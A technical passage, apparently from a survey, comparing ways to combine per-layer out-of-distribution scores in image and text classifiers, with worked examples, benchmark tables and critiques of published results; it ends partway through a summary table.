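Input A has scores of 2 at both layers, each with a p-value of 0.023. Fisher's method, which assumes the scores are independent, combines these into a p-value of 0.0044. But the scores have a correlation of 0.8, so the second adds little evidence to the first. Their sum is 4, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 + 2 \times 0.8} \approx 1.90$ across ID inputs, which gives a correct p-value of 0.0175, about four times the value from Fisher's method.

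The error grows with the number of layers. With twelve layers and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, Fisher's method has a false-alarm rate of about 21% at a threshold that should give 5%.

The next table compares the combined p-values of inputs A and B, at (2, −1), under several rules. The last column describes when the p-value is valid.

| Rule | Input A | Input B | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
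| Fisher's method | 0.0044 | 0.095 | Independent layers |
| Sum of the scores | 0.0175 | 0.30 | Gaussian scores with the known correlation |
| Simes' test | 0.023 | 0.046 | Independent or positively correlated Gaussian scores |
| Cauchy combination | 0.023 | 0.052 | Most forms of dependence, approximately, if the result is small |
| Ordered p-values with the divisor 1.5 | 0.034 | 0.068 | Any dependence |
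| Bonferroni correction | 0.046 | 0.046 | Any dependence |

The test on the ordered p-values uses a divisor of $1 + 1/2$ and leaves out $\varepsilon$ because we know the exact p-values in this example. Making the test valid under any dependence between the p-values raises A's p-value from 0.023 under Simes' test to 0.034.

At a 5% threshold, Simes' test and the Bonferroni correction flag B, but only because its layer-1 score is high. They don't respond to the mismatch between the layers. An input at (2, 1.6), which follows the ID pattern exactly, would get the same p-value of 0.046.

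The Cauchy combination converts each p-value into a number whose extreme values are very large, then averages these numbers:

$$T = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell \tan\big( (0.5 - p_\ell)\,\pi \big), \qquad p = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arctan T}{\pi},$$

where the weights $w_\ell$ are non-negative and sum to one. A p-value of 0.5 contributes 0, one of 0.01 contributes 32 and one of 0.001 contributes 318, each multiplied by its weight. A single very small p-value therefore dominates the average. If the p-values are uniform and independent, $T$ follows a standard Cauchy distribution. If they are all identical, it still does. Between these extremes, correlation has little effect on the far tail of the distribution, so the formula remains approximately right for small p-values.

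A p-value of 0.999 contributes −318 and can cancel one of 0.001, so an outlier that looks extremely unusual at one layer and extremely typical at another could go undetected.

### Five combination rules on the same layers

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion*, tested five rules on p-values from several layers:

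- **Benjamini–Hochberg** flags an input if $p_{(i)} \le \alpha i / L$ for any $i$, which here is Simes' test.
- **Adaptive Benjamini–Hochberg** estimates how many layers look normal and relaxes the thresholds accordingly.
- **Benjamini–Yekutieli** divides the thresholds by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/L$, the same correction for dependence that Magesh and colleagues use.
- **Fisher's method** and **the Cauchy combination** work as described above.

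The base score was the distance to the 50th-nearest ID example, and the classifier was a ResNet-18. The table gives averages over five outlier datasets, in percent. FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 24.09 | 95.78 | 67.84 | 83.37 |
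| Benjamini–Hochberg | 10.72 | 84.45 | 45.61 | 88.78 |
| Adaptive Benjamini–Hochberg | 10.30 | 84.47 | 42.79 | 89.04 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 10.64 | 84.33 | 45.48 | 87.89 |
| Fisher's method | 7.47 | 96.87 | 34.76 | 93.27 |
| Cauchy combination | 9.53 | 97.76 | 41.63 | 92.81 |

Fisher's method had the lowest FPR95 on both datasets, and the Cauchy combination had the highest AUROC on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, Fisher's method improved AUROC by almost ten points over the last layer.

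However, some of these numbers are inconsistent. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and Textures as the outliers, Li and colleagues report an FPR95 of 20.71% and an AUROC of 65.27% for Benjamini–Hochberg. A detector that catches 79% of outliers while flagging 5% of ID images must have an AUROC of at least $0.95 \times 0.79$, or about 75%. Both reported figures can be correct only if the detector flagged at least 18% of ID images rather than 5%.

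This could happen if Li and colleagues measured FPR95 at each rule's theoretical 5% threshold instead of adjusting the threshold until the detector accepted 95% of ID images. Correlated layers would then cause extra false alarms for Fisher's method too, and these would account for part of its drop in FPR95 from 24.09% to 7.47%. It is unclear from the paper which threshold they used. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the AUROC improvements for Fisher's method and the Cauchy combination are safer evidence.

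The gains were smaller with MSDNet, an image classifier that can give its answer at any of five exits. With CIFAR-10 and the energy score, Fisher's method lowered the average FPR95 from 32.00% at the last exit to 29.12%, but raised the FPR95 on SVHN from 34.09% to 40.02%. With CIFAR-100 and eight outlier datasets, Fisher's method had an average AUROC of 87.19%, compared with 85.31% for the best single exit, which an engineer could have identified only with outliers.

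Other experiments also favour adding evidence over using the smallest p-value. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* combined 24 scores from networks trained to recognise altered versions of the same image, rather than from the layers of one classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Fisher's method had an average AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 95.6% for Simes' test and 95.5% for the smallest p-value. Haroush and colleagues had also found Fisher's method better than Simes' test for combining layers. In all these benchmarks, the outliers probably shift many scores at once, which suits methods that add evidence across scores.

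### Recalibrating the combined score

Fisher's method can still give a valid false-alarm rate if the engineer ranks each new input's combined value among those of a fresh set of ID examples, as MaSF does in its last step. The fresh examples' values already reflect any dependence between the layers, so the engineer doesn't need to model it. But if the engineer tries several rules on the fresh set and keeps the one that gives the fewest false alarms, the set's scores no longer represent new inputs.

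*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* shows how recalibration can also give the stronger guarantee for one particular calibration set. Suppose the fresh set has $v$ examples, and the detector flags an input whose combined score would rank among the top $l$ of $v + 1$ places. If no scores tie, the false-alarm rate varies across fresh sets according to a beta distribution with parameters $l$ and $v + 1 - l$. The engineer chooses the largest $l$ for which this rate is at most $\alpha$ with probability $1 - \delta$.

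For a rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, the choices are:

| Fresh ID examples | Places flagged | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Top 2 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | Top 41 | 4.1% |
| 10,000 | Top 472 | 4.7% |

A thousand examples are enough for recalibration to use most of the allowance. The procedure of Magesh and colleagues needs about 24,000 for twelve layers, because it has to control every layer's p-value at once rather than a single score.

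Recalibrating the threshold on ID data also makes Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli the same detector, because both rank inputs by the smallest value of $p_{(i)}/i$ and differ only by a constant factor. Their AUROCs should be equal too, yet Li and colleagues report 92.58% and 67.73% for one MSDNet comparison. Capping the adjusted p-values at 1 could cause the gap, because it gives many inputs the same score.

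In the twelve-layer example with a correlation of 0.8, the Bonferroni correction flags only 2% of ID inputs, so recalibration can loosen its threshold until it flags the full 5%. The table shows the benefit as the share of outliers caught.

| Outliers | Mean of the scores | Bonferroni | Smallest p-value, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations higher at one layer | 10% | 91% | 96% |
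| 1 standard deviation higher at every layer | 30% | 16% | 28% |

With strongly correlated layers, the recalibrated smallest p-value detects widespread shifts almost as well as the mean does, and isolated shifts far better. The mean is much better at detecting widespread shifts when the layers are independent, where it detects 97% of the outliers in the second row, compared with about 46% for the smallest p-value.

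### Testing the score vector jointly

Recalibration corrects the false-alarm rate but leaves the ranking unchanged, so Fisher's method still scores B as less unusual than A. Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) go further and test the layers' scores jointly in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*. Their method, JTLA, uses held-out ID images and needs no outliers.

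Its base score looks at the classes of an image's $k$ nearest neighbours at each layer. Let $k_c$ be the number of neighbours from class $c$, and $\pi_c$ the usual share of that class among the neighbours of images with the same predicted label. The score is

$$\sum_{c} k_c \log \frac{k_c}{k \, \pi_c}.$$

Suppose images that the classifier labels as dogs usually have nine dogs and one cat among their ten nearest neighbours. An image with this mix of neighbours scores 0. An image with five dogs and five cats among its neighbours scores $5 \log(5/9) + 5 \log 5 \approx 5.1$.

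JTLA has two ways of combining the scores. One computes a value for every layer and every pair of layers, then applies Fisher's method to all of them. For a pair with scores $t_1$ and $t_2$, the value is

$$P(T_1 \ge t_1 \text{ and } T_2 \ge t_2),$$

the probability that an ID input scores at least as high at both layers. Raghuram and colleagues treat this as a p-value, but it isn't uniform for ID inputs. If the layers are independent, 20% of ID inputs have a pair value of 0.05 or less. JTLA sets its final threshold on ID data, which corrects the overall false-alarm rate.

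The pair values don't reveal mismatched layers either. In the two-layer example, A's pair value is about 0.010 and B's is 0.023. Almost every ID input with a layer-1 score of 2 or more has a layer-2 score above −1, so adding layer 2 to the test gives no further evidence against B.

The other way tests the whole score vector. For each vector $s$, JTLA computes $G(s)$, the average distance to its nearby ID score vectors, from about the $k/2$-th nearest to the $3k/2$-th. The p-value is the share of $N$ ID vectors that are at least as isolated:

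$$p(s) = \frac{\#\{n : G(s_n) \ge G(s)\}}{N}.$$

The joint test does not assume a form of dependence between the layers' scores, because which combinations are common is estimated from the ID vectors. With unlimited data from the Gaussian example, its p-values would be the same as for Mahalanobis distance on the score vector, so it would detect B and miss A. A few thousand ID vectors give only a rough estimate of a p-value as small as B's (about 0.00001), and the number of vectors needed to fill the space grows quickly with the number of layers.

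Raghuram and colleagues tested JTLA on handwritten digits with letters as outliers, and on CIFAR-10 with SVHN or CIFAR-100 images as outliers. JTLA outperformed two other detectors that don't use outlier data in every case, but did worse than the supervised Mahalanobis detector. To make the comparison fairer, they fitted the supervised detector on half of the outlier classes and tested it on the other half. They present these results only as graphs.

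The harmonic mean of the p-values, a rule designed to tolerate dependence, performed about as well as Fisher's method or slightly worse. Correcting for dependence didn't improve the ranking of inputs in these experiments, though it can still matter for the threshold.

### What a bound on false alarms leaves open

A detector that flags 5% of inputs at random has a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% but catches only 5% of film reviews. Such a detector would satisfy every guarantee in this section, because the guarantees concern only ID inputs. Magesh and colleagues state that no theory can guarantee a detection rate without some information about the possible outliers.

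The guarantees also hold only on average over ID inputs. If one rare intent makes up 1% of the bank's messages, the detector could flag every message with that intent and still stay below 5% overall. Calibrating separately for each intent would prevent this but needs more data. If customers start asking about a new type of card, the calibration messages no longer represent incoming messages, so the guarantee no longer holds, even for questions that the classifier would classify correctly.

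Recent detectors don't always control the joint false-alarm rate of their scores. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) calibrates an isolation forest, local outlier factor and a nearest-neighbour distance separately, each at 5%. Its strictest filter accepts an input only if all three detectors accept it. The paper states that this gives no joint guarantee. The filter's false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, or about 14% if the detectors were independent. Recalibrating the smallest of the three p-values would reduce it to 5%.

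Even when a test holds its false-alarm rate at 5%, most flagged messages are false alarms if outliers are rare. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) shows how to test many inputs with one score and bound the share of flagged inputs that are false alarms. The method accepts any score that treats ID inputs alike, so an engineer could use a combined layer score.

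## Choosing layers without outliers

The rules in the previous sections combine every layer they receive, including layers that add only noise. An engineer can instead drop some layers before combining the rest, or use a single layer for each input. If outliers are available, the engineer can search for the layers that detect them best. Without outliers, the engineer needs another sign that a layer is useful, such as how it scores ID inputs or how it responds to artificial stand-ins for outliers, like jigsaw images.

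In this section, FPR95 is the share of outliers a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images.

### A one-class SVM at every layer

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around one layer's embeddings of the training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) fits an SVM at every layer, measures each layer's detection error on an OOD dataset and keeps the layer with the lowest error.

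Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, removed the need for an OOD dataset. Their detector, LA-OOD, keeps the SVMs at all layers. The base score at layer $\ell$ is

$$s_\ell(z_\ell) = \rho_\ell - \sum_i \alpha_{\ell,i} \exp\big(-\gamma_\ell \lVert z_{\ell,i} - z_\ell \rVert^2\big).$$

The sum measures how similar the input is to the training examples, using non-negative weights $\alpha_{\ell,i}$ that add up to one. The constant $\gamma_\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and $\rho_\ell$ places the boundary at a score of 0. The final score is the highest layer score, which comes from the layer where the input looks most unusual.

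In the two-layer example, inputs A and B both get a score of 2. A threshold of about 1.85 flags 5% of ID inputs, so the detector catches both. But like the Bonferroni correction, it catches B only because of B's high layer-1 score.

Taking the maximum only makes sense if the layers' scores are comparable. Wang and colleagues standardise the embeddings before fitting the SVMs, which helps but doesn't guarantee comparable scores. An input infinitely far from every training example has a similarity of 0, so its score at layer $\ell$ is $\rho_\ell$, the highest score possible at that layer. If $\rho$ is 0.1 at layer 3 and 0.5 at layer 9, the most extreme outlier at layer 3 scores 0.1, while a banking question slightly outside the boundary at layer 9 could score 0.12. Converting each layer's scores to p-values would solve this.

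LA-OOD uses no real outliers. Wang and colleagues choose $\gamma_\ell$ with pseudo-outliers made from ID examples at the edge of the training data. They also fine-tune the classifier together with the SVMs, so the detector isn't purely post-hoc.

They compared LA-OOD with the 2019 method and used iSUN, a set of scene photographs, to choose the 2019 method's layer. The table gives AUROC in percent for VGG-16, an image classifier, with 13 SVMs attached.

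| Outliers | CIFAR-10, layer chosen on iSUN | CIFAR-10, LA-OOD | CIFAR-100, layer chosen on iSUN | CIFAR-100, LA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 88.03 | 87.26 | 75.10 | 72.48 |
| TinyImageNet | 87.10 | 88.39 | 79.84 | 80.57 |
| SVHN | 91.68 | 97.27 | 78.43 | 87.07 |
| Textures | 92.16 | 97.35 | 77.76 | 93.28 |
| Plain colours | 99.41 | 99.93 | 58.10 | 96.71 |

The layer chosen on iSUN works best on LSUN, which also contains scenes. LA-OOD does much better on house numbers, textures and plain colours, which earlier layers detect. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, layer 5 was best for SVHN and the last layer was best for LSUN, so no single layer would have suited both.

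Taking the maximum also beat the best single SVM when Wang and colleagues mixed all five kinds of outlier. The AUROC rose from 91.62% at the last layer to 93.73% with CIFAR-10, and from 83.71% at the third layer to 85.34% with CIFAR-100. But early layers can add false alarms without detecting more outliers. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, LA-OOD had an AUROC of 65.25% on LSUN, compared with 75.63% for the highest softmax probability.

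ESOOD, the runner-up to Prototype Fusion on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, also chooses a layer for each image.

### The best hidden layer as an oracle

Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how much a perfect choice of layer could gain. Their base score is the energy, which they compute from the numbers $z_{\ell,i}$ in a layer's output:

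$$E_\ell(x) = -\log \sum_i \exp(z_{\ell,i}).$$

Guglielmo and Masana then used the test outliers to find the oracle layer among the hidden layers. At some layers, outliers had lower energy than ID images, and they also reported whichever direction gave the better result. An engineer without outliers would not know which layer or direction to use.

They also tried three rules that need no outlier data on the vector of energies from all layers. The table shows average AUROC in percent for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. "Similar outliers" are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and "distant outliers" are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places.

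| Rule | Similar outliers | Distant outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the logits | 87.58 | 91.21 |
| Oracle hidden layer | 90.25 | 96.00 |
| Nearest neighbours of the energy vector | 85.09 | 88.98 |
| Autoencoder on the energy vector | 81.77 | 86.24 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the energy vector | 66.53 | 87.59 |

All three rules did worse on average than the logits alone. Mahalanobis distance beat the logits on digits, house numbers and textures, but on Places365 its AUROC was only 63.73%, against 89.25% for the logits. Guglielmo and Masana also report gains from the nearest-neighbour rule on digits, house numbers and textures, but in their table it is below the logits on all three. They conclude that aggregation doesn't yet solve the problem of choosing a layer.

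Even the oracle didn't always outperform the logits, because it could use only hidden layers. For the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC on similar outliers was 71.57%, compared with 80.91% for the logits. At the other extreme, the oracle raised the AUROC of an EfficientNet trained on ImageNet from 65.16% to 85.24% on similar outliers.

Hidden layers were also better at detecting altered ID images. For images with added random noise, the AUROC was 84.39% for the logits and 99.65% for the oracle. However, this shift is non-semantic, so a detector may not need to flag it.

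### Scoring CLIP's layers against class names

*Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to choose several layers using only unlabelled ID images, and applies it mainly to CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together on images and their captions. Both encoders output vectors of the same length, and an image's vector is close to that of a matching caption. CLIP can therefore classify images without further training. An engineer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the class whose caption is closest to the image.

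The image encoder's last step is a projection $g$ that converts its features into vectors comparable with captions. Meza De la Jara and colleagues apply the same projection to the features of earlier layers. If $t_c$ is the caption vector for class $c$, the score at layer $\ell$ is

$$S_\ell(x) = \max_c \frac{\exp\big(\cos(g(z_\ell), t_c)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\big(\cos(g(z_\ell), t_{c'})/\tau\big)}.$$

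This score is the highest softmax probability over the class names, so a high score means a typical image, which is the opposite of the usual convention. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the closest class, and the experiments use $\tau = 1$.

CLIP's $g$ was developed for the last layer only, so it may suit earlier features poorly. On their own, the earlier layers were generally worse than the last one, whereas in the text classifiers in MILTOOD-C, an oracle layer usually beat the last. The gains come from averaging, which can help even when the added layers are weaker.

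### The entropy rule

The engineer considers every subset of layers that includes the last. With 12 layers, each of the other 11 can be in or out, which gives $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ subsets. In the main experiments, Meza De la Jara and colleagues allow at most five layers, which leaves 562. The rule then works as follows:

1. For each subset $C$, average the scores of its layers for every image in an ID sample.
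2. Sort the averages into the bins of a histogram, and let $q_b$ be the share in bin $b$.
3. Compute the entropy $H(C) = -\sum_b q_b \ln q_b$.
4. Keep the subset with the lowest entropy, and use its average score for all new images.

Low entropy means that most ID images have similar scores, so an outlier with a different score should stand out. The search takes about 50 seconds on one graphics card.

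The table compares the FPR95 (in percent) of the last layer alone with that of the selected subset, using ImageNet as the ID data. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 are versions of CLIP's image encoder that split the image into squares of 16×16 and 32×32 pixels, respectively.

| Outliers | B/16, last layer | B/16, entropy rule | B/32, last layer | B/32, entropy rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 30.67 | 15.98 | 33.85 | 12.02 |
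| SUN (scenes) | 37.41 | 45.58 | 40.99 | 28.98 |
| Places (scenes) | 43.67 | 35.71 | 46.71 | 35.69 |
| Textures | 57.34 | 25.51 | 60.90 | 39.36 |
| Average | 42.27 | 30.70 | 45.61 | 29.01 |

The averages improve by 12 to 17 points, and the average AUROC rises from 90.83% to 93.54% for ViT-B/16 and from 89.87% to 93.42% for ViT-B/32. The exception is SUN with ViT-B/16, where the share of outliers accepted is eight percentage points higher with the selected subset than with the last layer, and an engineer without outliers would have no warning of this. The largest reductions in this table are on plants, animals and textures, although Meza De la Jara and colleagues write that the largest occur on scenes because early layers retain information about layout.

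The rule also helped with outliers that closely resemble ImageNet photographs. The Gram detector, MaSF and Prototype Fusion did poorly on such outliers in their own tests. Over two datasets of this kind, NINCO and SSB-Hard, the rule lowered FPR95 from 85.08% to 74.77%, which is still far too high for most uses.

With Pascal-VOC, a smaller set of object photographs, as the ID data, the rule lowered the average FPR95 of ViT-B/16 from 40.20% to 26.97%. The rule barely helped ViT-B/32, whose average fell from 44.80% to 43.77% and whose FPR95 on Places rose from 37.70% to 49.17%. Meza De la Jara and colleagues claim the best average on both ID datasets, but a competing method, SeTAR with GL-MCM, has a slightly lower FPR95 on Pascal-VOC (26.74%).

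### Differences between image models

Meza De la Jara and colleagues averaged layers in seven families of image models before testing the entropy rule. For models without a text encoder, they used the highest softmax probability from the model's classification step as the base score.

| Model | Training | FPR95 as more layers are averaged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 | Images with captions | Falls consistently |
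| CLIP ViT-L/14 (larger) | Images with captions | Rises for large subsets |
| Perception Encoder | Images with captions | Rises for large subsets |
| SigLIP 2 | Images with captions | Falls, but less reliably |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | Falls, but less reliably |
| MoCo v3 and MAE | Images without labels | Falls moderately |
| Supervised ViT | Labelled images | Hardly changes |

Three to six layers usually worked best. The comparison covers all subsets of each size and highlights the best one, but identifying that subset requires outliers. The comparison therefore shows what a good choice could achieve, not which layers the entropy rule would have chosen for each model.

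Like CLIP, Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 are trained on captions, so caption training doesn't explain the differences. Meza De la Jara and colleagues suggest that averaging helps when layers contain different information but mostly agree on the class. In CLIP's ViT-B models, the features change considerably from layer to layer, while the predicted class stays fairly stable. In supervised models, neighbouring layers are more redundant, and early layers give almost equal probabilities to all classes. SigLIP 2 gives nearly equal probabilities at every depth.

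The entropy rule's results for other versions of CLIP fit this pattern. It lowered the average FPR95 only from 37.16% to 37.09% for the larger ViT-L/14, but from 45.16% to 41.61% for RN50x4, a convolutional version. RN50x4's layers have different numbers of channels, so its features pass through a fixed random projection before $g$.

### What low entropy can miss

A score that is the same for every input has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible, but cannot detect out-of-distribution inputs. Every subset must contain the last layer, which rules out a completely constant score, but a subset can still include layers whose own scores are constant.

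Suppose the last layer's ID scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, so they fill eight bins of width 0.1 and have entropy $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. Suppose also that another layer gives every input a score of 0.5. Averaging the two layers moves the ID scores to between 0.3 and 0.7, so they fill four bins and the entropy drops to $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The average ranks all inputs exactly as the last layer does, so AUROC and FPR95 don't change. The rule would still choose the subset with the useless layer over the last layer alone, and perhaps over a subset with a useful layer that leaves the scores more spread out.

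This happens only if all subsets share the same bins. If each histogram runs from the lowest to the highest score of its own subset, the bins shrink along with the scores and the entropy stays at 2.08. But then a single image can determine the result. Suppose 1,000 ID scores are spread evenly over ten bins between 0 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 2.30. Adding one image with a score of 1 widens each bin to 0.1, so the other 1,000 scores all fall into the first bin and the entropy drops to about 0.008.

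Meza De la Jara and colleagues don't state where the bins begin and end. Their formula does rule out one option, equal bins between 0 and 1. With 1,000 classes and $\tau = 1$, the highest possible score occurs when the image has a cosine similarity of 1 to one caption and −1 to the other 999:

$$\frac{e}{e + 999\,e^{-1}} \approx 0.0073.$$

Even with 128 bins, the first bin would extend to 0.0078, so every ID score would fall into it. All subsets would then have an entropy of zero, and the rule couldn't choose between them. The bins must therefore have depended on the range of the scores, unless the code scales the similarities differently from the formula.

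The rule makes the same choice whatever the outliers are, and no choice of bins removes this limitation. In the two-layer example, let layer 2 be the last layer, so the candidates are layer 2 alone and the average of both layers. With shared bins, the rule picks the average because its standard deviation across ID inputs is 0.95, compared with 1 for layer 2. This slightly helps detect input A, which moves from 2 standard deviations above the ID mean to 2.1. But an outlier at (−1, 2), which is unusual only at the last layer, drops from 2 standard deviations to 0.53. With bins fitted to each subset, both candidates have the same Gaussian shape, so random variation in the ID sample determines the choice.

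### Evidence for the entropy rule

Meza De la Jara and colleagues defend the rule empirically. For CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, they plotted the entropy of many subsets against their average FPR95 over the four outlier datasets. Subsets with lower entropy tended to accept fewer outliers, and the relationship was stronger when the researchers allowed fewer layers. Adding constant layers can't explain the main results, because it would have left FPR95 at the last layer's level.

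The subsets overlap heavily, so the plot is weaker evidence than the same number of independent points would be. For ViT-B/32, the points form two clusters, one with low entropy and low FPR95 and the other close to the last layer's result. A single influential layer could produce this pattern if every subset that contains it falls into the first cluster. The plot would then show only that entropy identified one useful layer in one model.

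Results were stable with 16 to 128 bins and got worse outside that range. They were also stable for temperatures between 0.25 and 2. The entropy rule beat five other ways of choosing or averaging layers, including averaging all layers, but random subsets of layers did about as well on average. Meza De la Jara and colleagues argue that entropy is more consistent because results from random subsets vary a lot, but their figure doesn't show this variation.

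*Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026), a later paper by three of the same researchers, examined random subsets in more detail. For ViT-B/16, a random subset beat the last layer more than 60% of the time at most subset sizes. For ViT-B/32, it did so more than 90% of the time at larger sizes. Random choice lowered FPR95 by more than 12 points on most of the outlier datasets, similar to the gain from the entropy rule. Much of that gain therefore seems to come from averaging several CLIP layers, whichever they are.

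Meza De la Jara and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for averaging, stating that, under certain assumptions, the difference between the mean ID score and the mean OOD score is larger for the average than for any single layer. This can't be true, because the difference for the average is the average of the layers' differences. For example, averaging two layers with differences of 0.3 and 0.1 gives a difference of 0.2. The 2026 paper correctly states that adding a layer increases the difference only if that layer's own difference exceeds the current average. Averaging can still improve detection by making the scores less variable.

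### Choosing a subset for each image

The 2026 paper is mainly about Voyager, a detector that chooses a subset of CLIP's layers separately for each image. De la Jara and colleagues contrast it with earlier work, including that of Guglielmo and Masana, who they say ranked layers on small datasets to choose a single one instead of combining several. That description is incomplete. Guglielmo and Masana's ranking was an oracle that used the test outliers, and their experiments also combined the energies of all layers and included ImageNet.

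For ViT-B/16, Voyager chooses among 1,981 subsets of layers, each containing the last layer and up to eight others. The score $E_i(x)$ of subset $i$ is again the average of its layers' scores, here computed with GL-MCM, which adds a term for local patches to the comparison with class names. CLIP stays frozen. A small neural network, the router, takes the average of the image's features over all layers and outputs a probability for each subset. Voyager uses the score of the most probable subset.

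To train the router, De la Jara and colleagues need to know which subsets suit each training image. They compute the score $b_i$ that 95% of ID training images exceed under subset $i$, and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of the ID scores. The normalised score is

$$D_i(x) = \frac{E_i(x) - b_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The best subsets are those with the highest $D_i$ for an ID image and the lowest for an outlier. The router learns to spread its probability over the 32 best subsets for each training image, because the best one is often only slightly better than the next. A second training term pushes the average normalised score, with subsets weighted by the router's probabilities, towards 1 for ID images and −1 for outliers.

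Suppose subset 1 has $b = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, and subset 2 has $b = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.05$. An outlier with scores of 0.45 and 0.15 has normalised scores of −0.5 and −3, so the router should learn to use subset 2 for similar images.

At test time, however, Voyager compares the raw scores. An ID image sent to subset 2 with a score of 0.4 has a normalised score of 2, which makes it clearly typical. An outlier sent to subset 1 with a score of 0.45 has a normalised score of −0.5, but it ranks as more typical than the ID image because its raw score is higher. The router can also lower an image's score by sending it to a subset with generally low scores. Part of the router's effect could come from recognising outliers directly rather than from finding informative layers. De la Jara and colleagues report no test with normalised scores. They did train a plain classifier to separate ID images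 from the training outliers, and its FPR95 was at least 54%, so direct recognition is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

### The outliers that Voyager needs

De la Jara and colleagues trained the router on four ID images per class and 5,078 images from Wikimedia Commons that serve as outliers. They collected the outliers by searching for nouns at least two steps from every ID class in WordNet, a dictionary that links words by meaning. Voyager therefore uses outlier data, although it doesn't need examples of the outliers it will later face.

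With ImageNet as the ID data and ViT-B/16, Voyager has an average FPR95 of 18.86%, compared with 30.70% for the entropy rule. The two use different layer scores, which makes this comparison unreliable. In another experiment, De la Jara and colleagues kept the layer scores and candidate subsets the same and changed only the way of choosing:

| Choice of subset | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|
| Last layer only | 45.64 |
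| One fixed subset, chosen with the web images | 34.60 |
| The subset with the highest score for each image | 28.93 |
| Router (Voyager) | 18.86 |
| Oracle that knows whether each test image is ID or OOD | 7.06 |

Taking the highest score, as in the third row, requires neither outliers nor training. This rule uses the subset under which the image looks most typical, whereas LA-OOD uses the layer at which it looks most unusual. But De la Jara and colleagues tried several such rules and reported this one as the best on the test outliers, so it might not be the best elsewhere. The last layer's result is puzzling because the same paper's main table gives 35.25% for GL-MCM on that layer.

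They take the oracle's 7.06% as a sign of how much further a better router could improve, but an oracle that uses each image's label would do well even with useless scores. Suppose two subsets give every image independent random numbers, with the same distribution for ID images and outliers. The oracle takes the higher number for each ID image and the lower one for each outlier. Its AUROC is $5/6 \approx 0.83$, and with five such subsets it is above 0.99.

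The choice of training outliers makes a large difference. In the next table, their number stays at 5,078 and only their source changes.

| Training outliers | FPR95 on iNaturalist (%) | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikimedia Commons images | 3.93 | 18.86 |
| Flowers | 15.97 | 23.74 |
| Food | 15.32 | 24.36 |
| Cars | 18.79 | 25.75 |
| Small crops of ID images | 22.01 | 26.71 |
| Synthetic features made from ID images | 17.37 | 27.38 |
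| Birds | 19.40 | 28.56 |

The Wikimedia search was limited to animals, plants and manufactured objects. iNaturalist consists of plants and animals, and this similarity may partly explain the very low FPR95 on it. The Wikimedia images also helped on scenes, which the search didn't target. FPR95 on Places was 21.88% with these images, compared with 25.06% with the crops.

The version of Voyager that uses crops is the closest to outlier-free, because the crops are pseudo-outliers made from ID data. Its result of 26.71% is about eight points better than that of the fixed subset in the previous table, even though that subset was chosen with the help of the web images.

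The main result also depends on some favourable choices. A single router had an FPR95 between 21% and 28%, depending on its random starting point, so Voyager averages the scores of five routers. De la Jara and colleagues fixed the starting points in advance, but new sets of five had an average FPR95 of 19.91%. They also report that the chosen number of layers, network size and other settings performed best in every comparison on the test outliers, so these settings may suit other outliers less well.

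Gains on other versions of CLIP were smaller. With ViT-B/32, Voyager's average FPR95 was 28.62%, compared with 29.01% for the entropy rule, but its average AUROC was worse, at 92.39% compared with 93.42%. On iNaturalist, Voyager accepted 21.41% of outliers, while the entropy rule accepted 12.02%. With RN50x4, Voyager reduced FPR95 from 41.61% to 40.31%.

Training the five routers takes about two minutes once CLIP's features are stored, and choosing a subset adds 0.10 milliseconds to the 4.08 milliseconds GL-MCM takes with all 12 layers. The data are harder to obtain than the computing time. A bank that adapted the method to its text classifier would need only 308 labelled messages for its 77 intents, but it would also need several thousand messages on other subjects, and the results would depend on which subjects it picked.

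## How the methods compare

The table compares the detectors from the previous sections. The "Data" column lists the data an engineer needs to combine the layers, beyond the training data that the base scores require. "None" under "Guarantee" means that the published method has no proven limit on false alarms.

| Detector | Data | Choices left to the user | Correlated layers | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
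| Mean of the layer scores | None | Layers, scaling | Ignored | None | 0.03 ms per input |
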